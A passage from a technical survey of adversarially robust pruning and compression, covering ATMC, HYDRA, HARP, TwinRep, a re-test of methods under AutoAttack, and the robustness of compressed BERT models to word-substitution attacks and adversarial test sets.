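Either constraint is easy to enforce alone, but enforcing both at once is hard. Gui and colleagues therefore keep two copies of all the matrices, one for each constraint. They repeat four steps:

1. Compute PGD examples for a batch of images.
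2. Take a gradient step on the first copy, which lowers the adversarial loss and pulls this copy towards the second. Then keep only its $k$ largest entries.
3. Compute the second copy by sorting the entries of the first (plus $u$) into $2^b$ clusters and a fixed cluster at zero, and replacing each entry with its cluster's average.
4. Update $u$ as in the method of Ye and colleagues.

The table compares ATMC with two simpler methods on a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10, trained and attacked with PGD at 8/255. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy in percent. The columns show the number of remaining nonzero values as a share of the original weights.

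| Method | 0.5% remaining | 0.1% remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, then adversarial fine-tuning | 73.0 / 45.7 | 55.1 / 34.0 |
| Adversarial training with a limit on nonzero weights | 75.6 / 48.1 | 55.6 / 35.3 |
| ATMC, 32 bits | 75.7 / 48.8 | 56.8 / 36.1 |
| ATMC, 8 bits | 74.9 / 48.1 | 55.9 / 35.3 |

Most of the gain over magnitude pruning comes from enforcing sparsity during adversarial training, which the second method does too. Factorization adds less than a percentage point of robust accuracy, and 8-bit storage lowers robust accuracy by about the same amount.

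Gui and colleagues report that ATMC's 8-bit networks are four times smaller than the 32-bit ones, but they count only the stored values. With 0.5% of the entries remaining, storing the position of each nonzero entry takes at least another 9 bits, so using 8-bit values makes the networks at most about 2.4 times smaller. The robust accuracies may also be too high, since the paper tested against FGSM, 7-step PGD on the colour images and one other gradient attack.

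Gui and colleagues also pruned a network and fine-tuned it on clean images only. It kept high clean accuracy at many compression levels but lost most of its robustness, consistent with the effect of clean fine-tuning on quantized networks.

### HYDRA

ADMM still removes the smallest weights in the end. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, instead let the adversarial loss choose the weights directly. They give every weight a score, as edge-popup does, but they start from a trained robust network and fine-tune the result. The procedure is:

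1. **Train.** Train the dense network with a robust objective, for example adversarial training, for 100 epochs.
2. **Initialize.** In each layer $i$, set the scores in proportion to the trained weights:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}_i}}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\max|\theta_i|},$$

where the fan-in is the number of inputs to each neuron or filter.

3. **Learn the scores.** Freeze the weights. For 20 epochs, run the network with only the weights whose scores are largest in magnitude, attack it, and update all the scores, including those of inactive weights, to lower the adversarial loss.
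4. **Prune.** Remove the weights with the lowest scores, at the same sparsity in every layer.
5. **Fine-tune.** Train the remaining weights with the robust objective for another 100 epochs, starting from their values in step 1.

As in edge-popup, the straight-through estimator supplies the gradients, so a score rises if using its weight more would lower the loss.

A toy example shows how this can differ from magnitude pruning. Suppose a neuron has the four weights below, pruning can keep only two of them, and a larger output lowers the loss. An attack on the image lowers every incoming value by 0.3. A weight's contribution is the weight times its incoming value.

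| Weight | Incoming value, clean / attacked | Contribution, clean / attacked | Starting score | Score after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 0.80 / 0.56 | 1.22 | 7.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.77 | 1.97 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Magnitude pruning keeps the weights 0.8 and 0.5. HYDRA's starting scores rank the weights in the same order, so it begins with the same choice. For simplicity, this example assumes that each step adds a weight's contribution under attack to its score. The score of the 0.2 weight rises by 0.14 per step and that of the 0.5 weight by only 0.10, so the 0.2 weight ranks higher from the twelfth step, and HYDRA then keeps 0.8 and 0.2.

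If the scores were trained on clean images instead, the score of the 0.5 weight would rise by 0.25 per step and that of the 0.2 weight by only 0.20, so the choice of which weight to keep would never change. The attack removes most of the large weight's weak signal, but most of the small weight's strong signal survives. In real networks, Sehwag and colleagues found that HYDRA removed very small weights, as magnitude pruning does, but kept some fairly small weights in place of larger ones.

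The next table shows their clean and robust accuracy results for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts at 8/255. The dense network had 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| HYDRA with random starting scores | 74.8 / 45.2 | 72.5 / 42.3 | 65.4 / 36.8 |
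| Magnitude pruning | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning grows from 1.8 points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity to 7.6 at 99%. Much of this advantage depends on how the importance scores are initialized. When they were initialized randomly, their gradients were much smaller, training converged more slowly, and HYDRA did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity. The sparse network trained from scratch collapsed at 99% sparsity, which is consistent with the failures of Ye and colleagues' smallest networks.

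Learning the scores takes little time and data. Five epochs gave large gains, and about 5,000 training images were enough to show a clear benefit. HYDRA's whole procedure takes about 1.1 times as long as magnitude pruning, and the ADMM method takes 1.36 times as long as HYDRA.

Most of HYDRA's CIFAR-10 figures come from training with 500,000 extra images with automatically generated labels, so they are not comparable with results from the standard training set. To compare HYDRA fairly with ADMM, Sehwag and colleagues started from the same dense VGG16 and used the same adversarial training without the extra images. HYDRA's robust accuracy was then 45.1% against ADMM's 44.4% at 90% sparsity, and 37.9% against 34.1% at 99%. On MobileNet-v2, which is already compact, ADMM failed to train at 99% sparsity, while HYDRA reached 26.4% robust accuracy.

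The pruned networks were not especially vulnerable to a stronger attack. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 48.3% for the dense VGG16 and 44.8% at 95% sparsity, both almost four points lower than under PGD. Sehwag and colleagues also quantized their networks to 8 bits after pruning, which reduced accuracy by less than half a point, even at 99% sparsity.

### HYDRA with certified objectives

HYDRA's steps 1, 3 and 5 can also use a loss that leads to provable robustness. Sehwag and colleagues tried MixTrain, CROWN-IBP and randomized smoothing. The first two are forms of certified training that track ranges of values through the network. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer, and the size of the majority determines a certified radius.

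The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. This is accuracy under PGD for adversarial training, and certified accuracy at a smaller budget, about 2/255, for the other objectives. The two range-based methods work only with small networks, so their rows use a convolutional network with 2.5 million weights.

| Objective | Dense | Magnitude, 90% | HYDRA, 90% | Magnitude, 99% | HYDRA, 99% |
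|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.9 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 34.1 | 41.7 |
| Randomized smoothing | 61.1 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 44.1 | 54.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 45.5 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 34.6 | 39.4 |
| MixTrain | 47.7 | 47.1 | 49.6 | 25.8 | 35.3 |

With CROWN-IBP, even magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy at 90% sparsity, much as it did in the certified-training experiments of Li, Chen and colleagues. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA outperformed magnitude pruning under all four objectives, but every network lost considerable robustness.

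HYDRA can also search for a robust subnetwork inside a network trained only on clean images. Sehwag and colleagues started with such a VGG16, which had 0% robust accuracy. They used the adversarial loss to learn scores that determine which weights to keep at 50% sparsity, and did no fine-tuning. The resulting subnetwork had 43.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the adversarially trained dense network. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore provide much of the robustness that adversarial training usually achieves by changing their values, at least at moderate sparsity.

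### HARP

HYDRA and the ADMM method prune every layer to the same sparsity. At extreme sparsity, this leaves almost no weights in small layers. The input layer of the VGG16 in the following experiments has 1,728 weights, so 99.9% uniform sparsity leaves two to process the whole image.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, propose a method called HARP that also learns how much to prune in each layer. Let $a_t$ be the share of weights to keep in the whole network. The share that layer $l$ keeps is

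$$a^{(l)} = (1-a_{\min})\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r^{(l)}\big) + a_{\min}, \qquad a_{\min} = 0.1\,a_t ,$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is a trainable number and the sigmoid keeps the share between $a_{\min}$ and 1. HARP starts from a robust dense network and, with the weights frozen, learns the numbers $r$ and HYDRA-style scores $S$ together:

$$\min_{r,\,S}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta \odot m, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \gamma \cdot \max\Big\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{a_t \cdot \text{all weights}} - 1,\; 0\Big\}.$$

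The second term penalizes a network that is still too large. If a network of 10,000 weights may keep 100 and currently keeps 400, the penalty is 3. Once it keeps 100 or fewer, the penalty is zero, so there is no reward for pruning more than necessary.

HARP raises $\gamma$ in steps. At first the adversarial loss dominates, and in Zhao and Wressnegger's example the network keeps about 10% of its weights. The growing penalty then shrinks the network to the target size. After that $\gamma$ stays constant, and the method searches for the most robust network of that size. This phase lasts 20 epochs, and 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning follow.

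The table shows results from Zhao and Wressnegger for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack run at 8/255. The dense network had 82.9% clean accuracy and 45.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. BCS-P prunes during training by sampling which connections to use.

| Method | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 71.4 / 37.6 | 26.4 / 18.8 |
| HYDRA | 75.5 / 40.9 | 34.6 / 24.0 |
| BCS-P | 71.8 / 40.6 | 23.8 / 12.0 |
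| HARP | 80.1 / 45.6 | 63.8 / 34.3 |

At 99% sparsity, the network pruned with HARP was as robust as the dense one. At 99.9%, it had only about 11,000 weights and kept three quarters of the dense network's robust accuracy.

Zhao and Wressnegger then tested the two parts of HARP separately on the same PGD-trained ResNet-18. At 99% sparsity, learning only the layer shares gave 46.6% accuracy under 10-step PGD, learning only the scores gave 43.7%, and learning both gave 50.4%. At 99.9%, learning only the scores did better than learning only the layer shares (35.9% versus 27.5%), and learning both gave 39.4%.

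Much of HARP's advantage does not require learning the sparsity of each layer. LAMP, an existing rule, sets these sparsities from the dense weights with almost no computation. When Zhao and Wressnegger gave HYDRA the layer sparsities from LAMP, HYDRA's accuracy under PGD at 99% sparsity rose to 50.1%, almost the same as HARP's. The ADMM method's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 48.3%. At 99.9% sparsity, HARP was still 3.5 points ahead of HYDRA with LAMP, but on ImageNet the LAMP sparsities made HYDRA worse.

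Results are less favourable on ImageNet, where no method in this comparison came close to preserving robustness. Before pruning, a ResNet-50 had 28.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. At 90% sparsity, its accuracy was 22.6% with HARP and 19.9% with HYDRA. At 99% sparsity, it was 11.2% with HARP and 10.1% with HYDRA.

On SVHN, the ranking of pruning methods sometimes depended on the attack. Zhao and Wressnegger pruned a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES to 99% sparsity. HARP had higher accuracy than HYDRA under PGD (57.8% against 49.1%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (36.4% against 40.7%). The dense network's accuracy was also 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so plain PGD was too weak for these networks in general, but it overestimated HARP's robustness the most.

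### TwinRep

TwinRep prunes during a single run of adversarial training. Piras and colleagues describe it as writing the weights as an entry-by-entry product of two matrices,

$$\theta = W_1 \odot W_2 ,$$

and training both. The method then removes the weights whose products are smallest, and it can remove individual weights or whole filters. The two matrices multiply into one once training is over, so the finished network needs no extra memory.

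Piras and colleagues compare the effect of the product to that of weight decay, the common penalty on squared weights. The algebra suggests why it should also encourage sparsity. Suppose training applies ordinary weight decay of strength $\lambda$ to both factors $a$ and $b$ of a weight $w = ab$. The cheapest way to produce $w$ uses factors of equal size, and the penalty is then

$$\min_{ab\,=\,w}\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a^2 + b^2\big) = \lambda\,|w| .$$

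Ordinary weight decay on $w$ itself would give $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. The product form doubles this penalty for a weight of 1 and multiplies it by 200 for a weight of 0.01. It therefore has little effect on large weights, but pushes small weights to zero unless they are useful. The appendix of *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (2026) traces this link to a 1998 proof by Grandvalet for linear models, and cites later work in which products favour sparse solutions even without weight decay.

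Such a penalty might also help $\ell_\infty$ robustness directly, as a penalty on individual weights did in the digit network of Barsbey and colleagues.

Piras and colleagues report that, in TwinRep's original evaluation, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 49.3% accuracy under PGD at 90% sparsity and 47.1% at 95%. With filter pruning at 50% sparsity, its accuracy under PGD was 48.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack is lower for these networks, as it is for most of the methods here.

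### Other methods, by time and criterion

Piras and colleagues classify their 26 methods by when they prune and how they choose the weights. Fifteen prune a trained network and then fine-tune it. Six first search for a sparse subnetwork, as lottery-ticket methods do, and then train it (or, in one case, use it without training). Five prune while the network trains. The table combines the two classifications and gives the number of methods and some examples in each cell.

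| Criterion | After training | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest magnitude | 1 | 5 (Robust Bird) | 1 (Flying Bird) |
| Smallest magnitude, after constrained optimization | 3 (ADMM, PwoA, Deadwooding) | – | 1 (DNR) |
| Smallest magnitude, after shrinking the weights | 1 (RSR) | – | 1 (TwinRep) |
| Lowest importance score | 9 (HYDRA, HARP, MAD) | 1 (RST) | 1 (InTrain) |
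| Other | 1 (RFP) | – | 1 (BCS-P) |

ATMC is missing from their list. It would fit beside DNR, since it solves a constrained problem during adversarial training.

The methods that prune by constrained optimization differ mainly in the steps after pruning. PwoA prunes with ADMM but replaces adversarial fine-tuning with distillation from the robust dense network. Deadwooding uses a different solver and fine-tunes with both distillation and adversarial training. DNR extends the ADMM approach to a single training run, in which it moves weights between layers and restores some of the deleted ones. RSR does not use a solver, and instead adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights to adversarial training and then deletes the smallest weights.

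The importance scores vary more. HYDRA, HARP and InTrain learn them by gradient descent on the adversarial loss, while other methods compute them from the trained network:

- MAD estimates how much the adversarial loss would change without each weight, using an approximation of the loss's curvature, and removes the weights that matter least. In the comparison of Zhao and Wressnegger, it matched HARP at 90% sparsity but fell well behind at 99%. They took MAD's figures from its original paper because they could not fully reproduce them.
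- FSRP removes filters according to the high-frequency content of their outputs, on the theory that adversarial perturbations lie mainly in the high frequencies.
- BNAP multiplies the weights by the scaling factors of the normalization layers, which it treats as a sign of the same high-frequency content.

RST, the method most similar to edge-popup, searches a network of random weights for a robust subnetwork. HYDRA's VGG16 experiment is similar but starts from weights trained to classify clean images.

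Adversarial training is the standard objective both before and after pruning, with grouped kernel pruning (SR-GKP) as an exception.

Most methods that prune a trained network do so in a single round. Piras and colleagues found that studies comparing one round with several saw negligible differences. By contrast, the rewound networks of Diffenderfer and colleagues needed several rounds to keep their accuracy on corrupted images. Methods that use a learned score or an ADMM penalty may have less to gain from repeated pruning because they gradually adjust the choice of weights within one round.

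## Adversarial pruning methods re-tested with one attack protocol

The published results for these methods come from different dense networks, sparsity levels and attacks, so comparing them directly does not give a fair ranking. Only nine of the 26 methods were originally tested with AutoAttack, and most of those only on a few selected networks, with PGD used for the rest. Piras and colleagues therefore pruned new networks with the available code and attacked them all in the same way.

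### The benchmark

Piras and colleagues counted 11 available implementations, and their results cover ten methods. All ten can remove individual weights, and they ran these at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity. Four can also remove filters, which they ran at 50%, 75% and 90%. With two architectures (ResNet-18 and VGG16) and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN), this makes 168 networks. They ran AutoAttack on the whole test set with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They trained HYDRA without the extra images that its developers had used, since the other methods had none.

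The benchmark uses the same attack, architectures and sparsity levels for every method, but each method keeps its own training recipe, including the dense network it starts from. With only one network per combination, a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

Some of the code did not work as published. On CIFAR-10, MAD scored about 5 points below its published results and RST about 15 points below. MAD often failed to train on SVHN, and so did the ADMM method with ResNet-18. Low scores for MAD and RST may therefore reflect the code or its settings rather than the methods. Piras and colleagues had to add SVHN support to five methods, and they dropped two other implementations, SR-GKP and BCS-P, because of bugs or because they could not extend them to the chosen networks. They base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10 and invite the methods' developers to submit better networks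 to a public leaderboard.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the percent accuracy under AutoAttack of ResNet-18 networks with individual weights removed, except in the last column, which gives clean accuracy at the highest sparsity. LAMP is a rule that sets each layer's sparsity from the dense weights. Methods without a dense figure do not start from an adversarially trained dense network, and Piras and colleagues list no dense figures for the two magnitude-pruning baselines.

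| Method | Dense start | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% | Clean, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 83.1 |
| Flying Bird | – | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 75.4 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 | 72.2 |
| ADMM | 44.4 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 | 71.2 |
| Robust Bird | – | 43.4 | 44.6 | 37.1 | 69.4 |
| TwinRep | – | 42.9 | 41.5 | 36.1 | 65.0 |
| PwoA | 49.5 | 45.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 76.3 |
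| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | – | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 | – |
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 | – |

Flying Bird is the most robust at 90% and 95% sparsity, and HARP is the most robust at 99%. At 90%, the results depend heavily on how robust each dense network was before pruning. HARP lost 4.1 points and the ADMM method only 0.7, but HARP still finished 1.7 points ahead because its dense network was five points more robust. The pruning method matters more at 99%, where HARP lost 4.0 points, ADMM 7.2 and HYDRA 8.1. PwoA lost more than 20, although it started from the same dense network as HARP.

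HARP's robust accuracy differs by only a fraction of a point between 90% and 99% sparsity, which is odd because the second network has a tenth as many weights. Its pruned networks also have higher clean accuracy than the dense network listed for it (83.4% at 90% sparsity, against 81.3%). The dense network that Zhao and Wressnegger trained with PGD for their original experiments is much closer to the pruned ones, with 82.9% clean and 45.3% robust accuracy. The pruned networks may therefore have been made from a similar dense network. If so, HARP lost almost no robustness here, and the 4-point loss comes from a mismatched baseline.

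### HARP and HYDRA from the same training recipe

A later experiment removes most of this uncertainty. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a team that includes the developers of HARP, reran HARP and HYDRA, using TRADES for the dense training and fine-tuning of both. They also tested S2AP, a change to the pruning step.

S2AP addresses a weakness of learned scores. The mask keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores, so a tiny change in the scores near the cut-off can swap many weights in and out. S2AP looks for scores that still give a low adversarial loss after a small, harmful change $z$:

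$$\min_{s}\; \max_{z}\; \hat L\big(\theta \odot M(s+z, k)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z_l\| \le \gamma\,\|s_l\| \text{ for every layer } l ,$$

where $\hat L$ is the adversarial loss and $M$ turns scores into a mask. In each training step, the method moves the scores a little in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient at that point, updates the scores with it and then undoes the first move. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ is 0.001. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, in percent.

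| Network | Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.5 | 50.3 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 48.3 | 49.5 | 43.0 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 42.2 | 43.0 | 36.1 | 37.2 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 90% | 50.5 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 95% | 50.6 | 51.0 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 99% | 44.7 | 44.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

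HARP still beats HYDRA on ResNet-18, by 2.7 points at 90% sparsity and 6.1 at 99%, so a better dense network does not fully explain its lead in the benchmark. But with a more robust starting recipe, HARP's robustness falls by seven points between 90% and 99% sparsity instead of staying at 45% as it did in the benchmark. On the WideResNet, which has more weights to spare, the two methods are almost equal at 90% sparsity.

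S2AP's gains are small. For HYDRA on ResNet-18, all three are within one standard deviation of the repeated measurements. S2AP also perturbs the remaining weights in the same way during fine-tuning, so the better mask accounts for only part of the difference. Before fine-tuning, S2AP changed the robust accuracy of the HARP ResNet-18 by +0.2, −0.6 and +0.9 points at the three sparsity levels. It helped a VGG16 at 99% sparsity far more, raising the robust accuracy of HARP's mask from 24.2% to 36.4%. After fine-tuning, that lead shrank to 0.7 points, which suggests that fine-tuning can repair a poor mask.

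Piras and colleagues also pruned a small vision transformer for CIFAR-10 with HYDRA, which they describe as the first test of adversarial pruning on a transformer. The pruned model had 26.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 20% sparsity and 24.7% at 50%, with clean accuracy around 63%. S2AP added about one point. They did not try HARP because its layer sparsities do not transfer directly to transformers. Nobody has yet shown what happens to a robust transformer at the 90% or 99% sparsity common for convolutional networks.

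### How much PGD had overestimated

Piras and colleagues compared their AutoAttack results with the PGD results in the original papers. The next table shows these results, in percent, for CIFAR-10 networks with individual weights removed.

| Method and network | Sparsity | Published, PGD | Re-test, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.3 | 42.9 | 6.4 |
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.1 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
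| Robust Bird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.1 | 43.4 | 5.7 |
| Robust Bird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.5 | 44.6 | 2.9 |
| Flying Bird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 51.0 | 46.5 | 4.5 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 93.75% / 90% | 47.0 | 43.7 | 3.3 |
| ADMM, VGG16 | 93.75% / 90% | 45.0 | 39.9 | 5.1 |

The gap for ADMM is larger than the table shows, because the re-tested networks kept more weights than the published ones. The differences for filter pruning were smaller, mostly 2 to 3 points.

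Piras and colleagues call these differences overestimation, but they reflect both a stronger attack and a newly trained network. The stronger attack probably accounts for about four points, because Chen and colleagues' dense and sparse networks scored that much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. That would explain most of the 4.5 points that Flying Bird lost in the re-test. The larger gaps for TwinRep and Robust Bird probably include some loss from imperfect reproduction. Differences between training runs also play a part, since Robust Bird's re-tested network was more robust at 95% sparsity than at 90%.

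This overestimation is much milder than what gradient masking causes in quantized networks, but it still affects comparisons between papers. Most methods in the benchmark are less than five points apart, so a method tested with PGD could seem to beat a better one tested with AutoAttack.

### Choosing the sparsity of each layer

HARP and Flying Bird were the only methods with more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, and they did so on both ResNet-18 and VGG16. Piras and colleagues suggest that these two methods lead because they adjust the sparsity of each layer, while HYDRA and the ADMM method prune every layer equally. The two methods' lead is less consistent than they claim. On VGG16 at 90% sparsity, HYDRA had 43.8% robust accuracy and HARP had 42.8%, and at 95% both HYDRA and Robust Bird were ahead of HARP. Flying Bird also differs from the others in that it trains a sparse network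 from the start.

Their test with magnitude pruning is cleaner because it changes only the layer sparsities. LAMP scores each weight against the larger weights in its own layer:

$$\mathrm{score}(w_i) = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_{|w_j| \ge |w_i|} w_j^2},$$

where the sum includes $w_i$ itself. It then removes the lowest scores in the whole network. Suppose one layer has the weights 3 and 1 and another has 0.3 and 0.2. A global magnitude cut that removes two of the four weights would delete 0.3 and 0.2 and leave the second layer empty. The LAMP scores are 1 and 0.1 in the first layer and 1 and 0.31 in the second, so LAMP deletes 1 and 0.2, and each layer keeps a weight. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, which protects small layers.

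On ResNet-18, LAMP raised the robust accuracy of magnitude pruning by 2.5 points at 90% sparsity and 6.9 at 99%. On VGG16, the gain was 4.6 to 5.6 points at every sparsity level. The HARP paper had reported similar gains for HYDRA.

Piras and colleagues conclude that simple methods can often beat complex ones if they choose layer sparsities well. The evidence supports this mainly at extreme sparsity. At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning with LAMP beat PwoA by eight points and TwinRep by a small margin on ResNet-18, and it beat the ADMM method by 1.8 points on VGG16. At 90% on ResNet-18, it beat only MAD and RST, the two failed reproductions, and a one-shot lottery-ticket method that also prunes by magnitude. Piras and colleagues also point out that few of the surveyed papers had compared their criterion with plain magnitude pruning.

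### Filter pruning and other datasets

Removing filters reduced robustness more than removing single weights did, except with TwinRep. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, HARP's ResNet-18 had 45.4% robust accuracy with single weights removed and 41.6% with filters removed. ADMM's had 43.7% and 37.3%, and TwinRep's had 42.9% and 44.3%. TwinRep was the best filter-pruning method at every sparsity level on both architectures, and its VGG16 lost only one point of robust accuracy between 50% and 90% sparsity.

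On SVHN, the results vary too erratically to rank the methods reliably. Flying Bird's ResNet-18 had 39.8% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, 47.4% at 95% and 41.8% at 99%. TwinRep with filter pruning went from 37.3% at 50% sparsity to 45.3% at 75%. Removing more weights is unlikely to add eight points of robustness, so these jumps probably come from training. The *S2AP* experiments, which used TRADES, reversed the order of HARP and HYDRA. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA's ResNet-18 had 40.8% robust accuracy and HARP's had 35.2%. Zhao and Wressnegger had reported nearly the same figures in their own paper, so this reversal seems real.

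On ImageNet, Piras and colleagues re-tested only HARP and HYDRA, using ResNet-50. HARP had 23.4% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and 12.6% at 99%, and HYDRA had 21.4% and 10.4%. HARP also ranked above HYDRA on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, both methods lose about half of their robust accuracy between 90% and 99% sparsity.

### Rankings at other attack budgets

AutoAttack at 8/255 measures robust accuracy at only one perturbation budget. To measure it at every budget in one run, Piras and colleagues used HO-FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image. If a network classifies five images correctly and the smallest successful perturbations are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 (in units of 1/255), its robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4 and 40% at a budget of 8. A fixed-budget attack would need a separate run for each budget. For each network, Piras and colleagues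 tuned HO-FMN's settings on 2,048 images and then attacked the rest.

They compared HARP, HYDRA and Flying Bird on CIFAR-10. HARP was the most robust at small attack budgets, Flying Bird usually led only in a narrow window around 8/255, and HYDRA was always ahead at large budgets. HARP's lead at small budgets is consistent with its higher clean accuracy, which is where each curve starts. At 90% sparsity, clean accuracy was 83.4% for HARP, 80.7% for Flying Bird and 76.7% for HYDRA. Flying Bird's first place in the table above therefore depends on the budget the field happens to use, and HARP would be a better choice against weaker attacks and HYDRA against stronger ones. HO-FMN is a single gradient attack, so its curves are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could shift the points where they cross.

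### Dense networks for comparison

None of these pruned networks comes close to the best dense ones. The table gives percentages for some CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench as of April 2026, at the same budget of 8/255.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | synthetic | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.2 | 67.7 |
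| WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.4 | 58.5 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | none | 86.1 | 58.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million synthetic | 84.6 | 55.5 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10, pruned with HYDRA | yes | 89.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-18, pruned with DNR | none | 87.3 | 40.4 |

The dense ResNet-18 networks in the benchmark had 43.5% to 49.5% robust accuracy, so a better training recipe adds at least three points without extra images. Synthetic images add as many as six more points for a network of about the same size. Both gains are as large as the differences between the better pruning methods at 90% sparsity. Without extra images, the larger WideResNet-34-20 has robust accuracy 5.6 points higher than the ResNet-18.

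Pruning can largely preserve these gains. HYDRA's pruned WideResNet-28-10, trained with extra images, is only 2.4 points less robust than the dense network with the same architecture trained with unlabelled photographs. It is also 11 points more robust than any ResNet-18 in the benchmark pruned to 90% sparsity. The benchmark's networks had neither extra images nor the latest training recipes, so their scores are useful for comparing methods under modest training. A developer with more data could probably reach much higher robustness at the same sparsity.

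## Compressed language models under changed and adversarial inputs

An attacker can shift every pixel of an image by up to 8/255, but text changes only in whole characters and words, so researchers try to change the wording while keeping the meaning. Some changes are random, like image corruptions. These include typos, switched letter case, arbitrary synonyms, and paraphrases produced by translating a sentence into German and back. In an adversarial attack, a program searches for substitutions that make the model err. Adversarial test sets are fixed collections of examples on which a common shortcut gives the wrong answer. Out-of-domain test sets contain text of a different kind from the training data, much as CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs.

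### Compressed versions of BERT

Early studies used BERT, a 2018 language model with about 109 million weights that developers fine-tune for one task at a time. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned it on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They attacked the model with TextFooler, which queries it repeatedly and swaps words for similar ones until the answer changes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

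| Model | Clean | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.5 | 8.1 |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 80.7 | 40.2 |
| 8-bit, rounded after training, then fine-tuned | 82.9 | 7.1 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 83.4 | 6.8 |
| 45% of attention heads removed | 80.9 | 9.1 |
| 45% of attention heads removed, then fine-tuned | 83.2 | 7.2 |
| DistilBERT (distilled, half the layers) | 82.4 | 5.9 |

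Rounding BERT to 8 bits after training made its accuracy under attack five times as high, but fine-tuning the rounded model removed the gain. Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as a regularizer and that fine-tuning makes the model overfit again. Low precision cannot be the whole cause, since the other two 8-bit models had no such robustness. The output probabilities of the model that was only rounded differed most from the original's, so they may have guided the attack's search poorly. Running the adversarial sentences found on the original BERT through this model would test that explanation, but Xu and colleagues report no such transfer attack.

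Pruning hurt accuracy more clearly on adversarial test sets. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) removed BERT's smallest weights during fine-tuning. They tested the models trained on MNLI on HANS, which contains sentence pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" that share all their words although neither implies the other. They also trained models on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, and tested them on PAWS, whose pairs have similar words but often different meanings. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

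| Model | Weights (millions) | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 | 84.2 | 59.8 | 90.9 | 48.9 |
| 20% sparsity | 87 | 84.4 | 55.5 | 90.7 | 47.2 |
| 40% sparsity | 65 | 84.0 | 54.7 | 90.5 | 46.6 |
| 60% sparsity | 44 | 83.4 | 52.8 | 90.2 | 45.9 |
| 70% sparsity | 33 | 81.8 | 52.2 | 89.5 | 45.4 |
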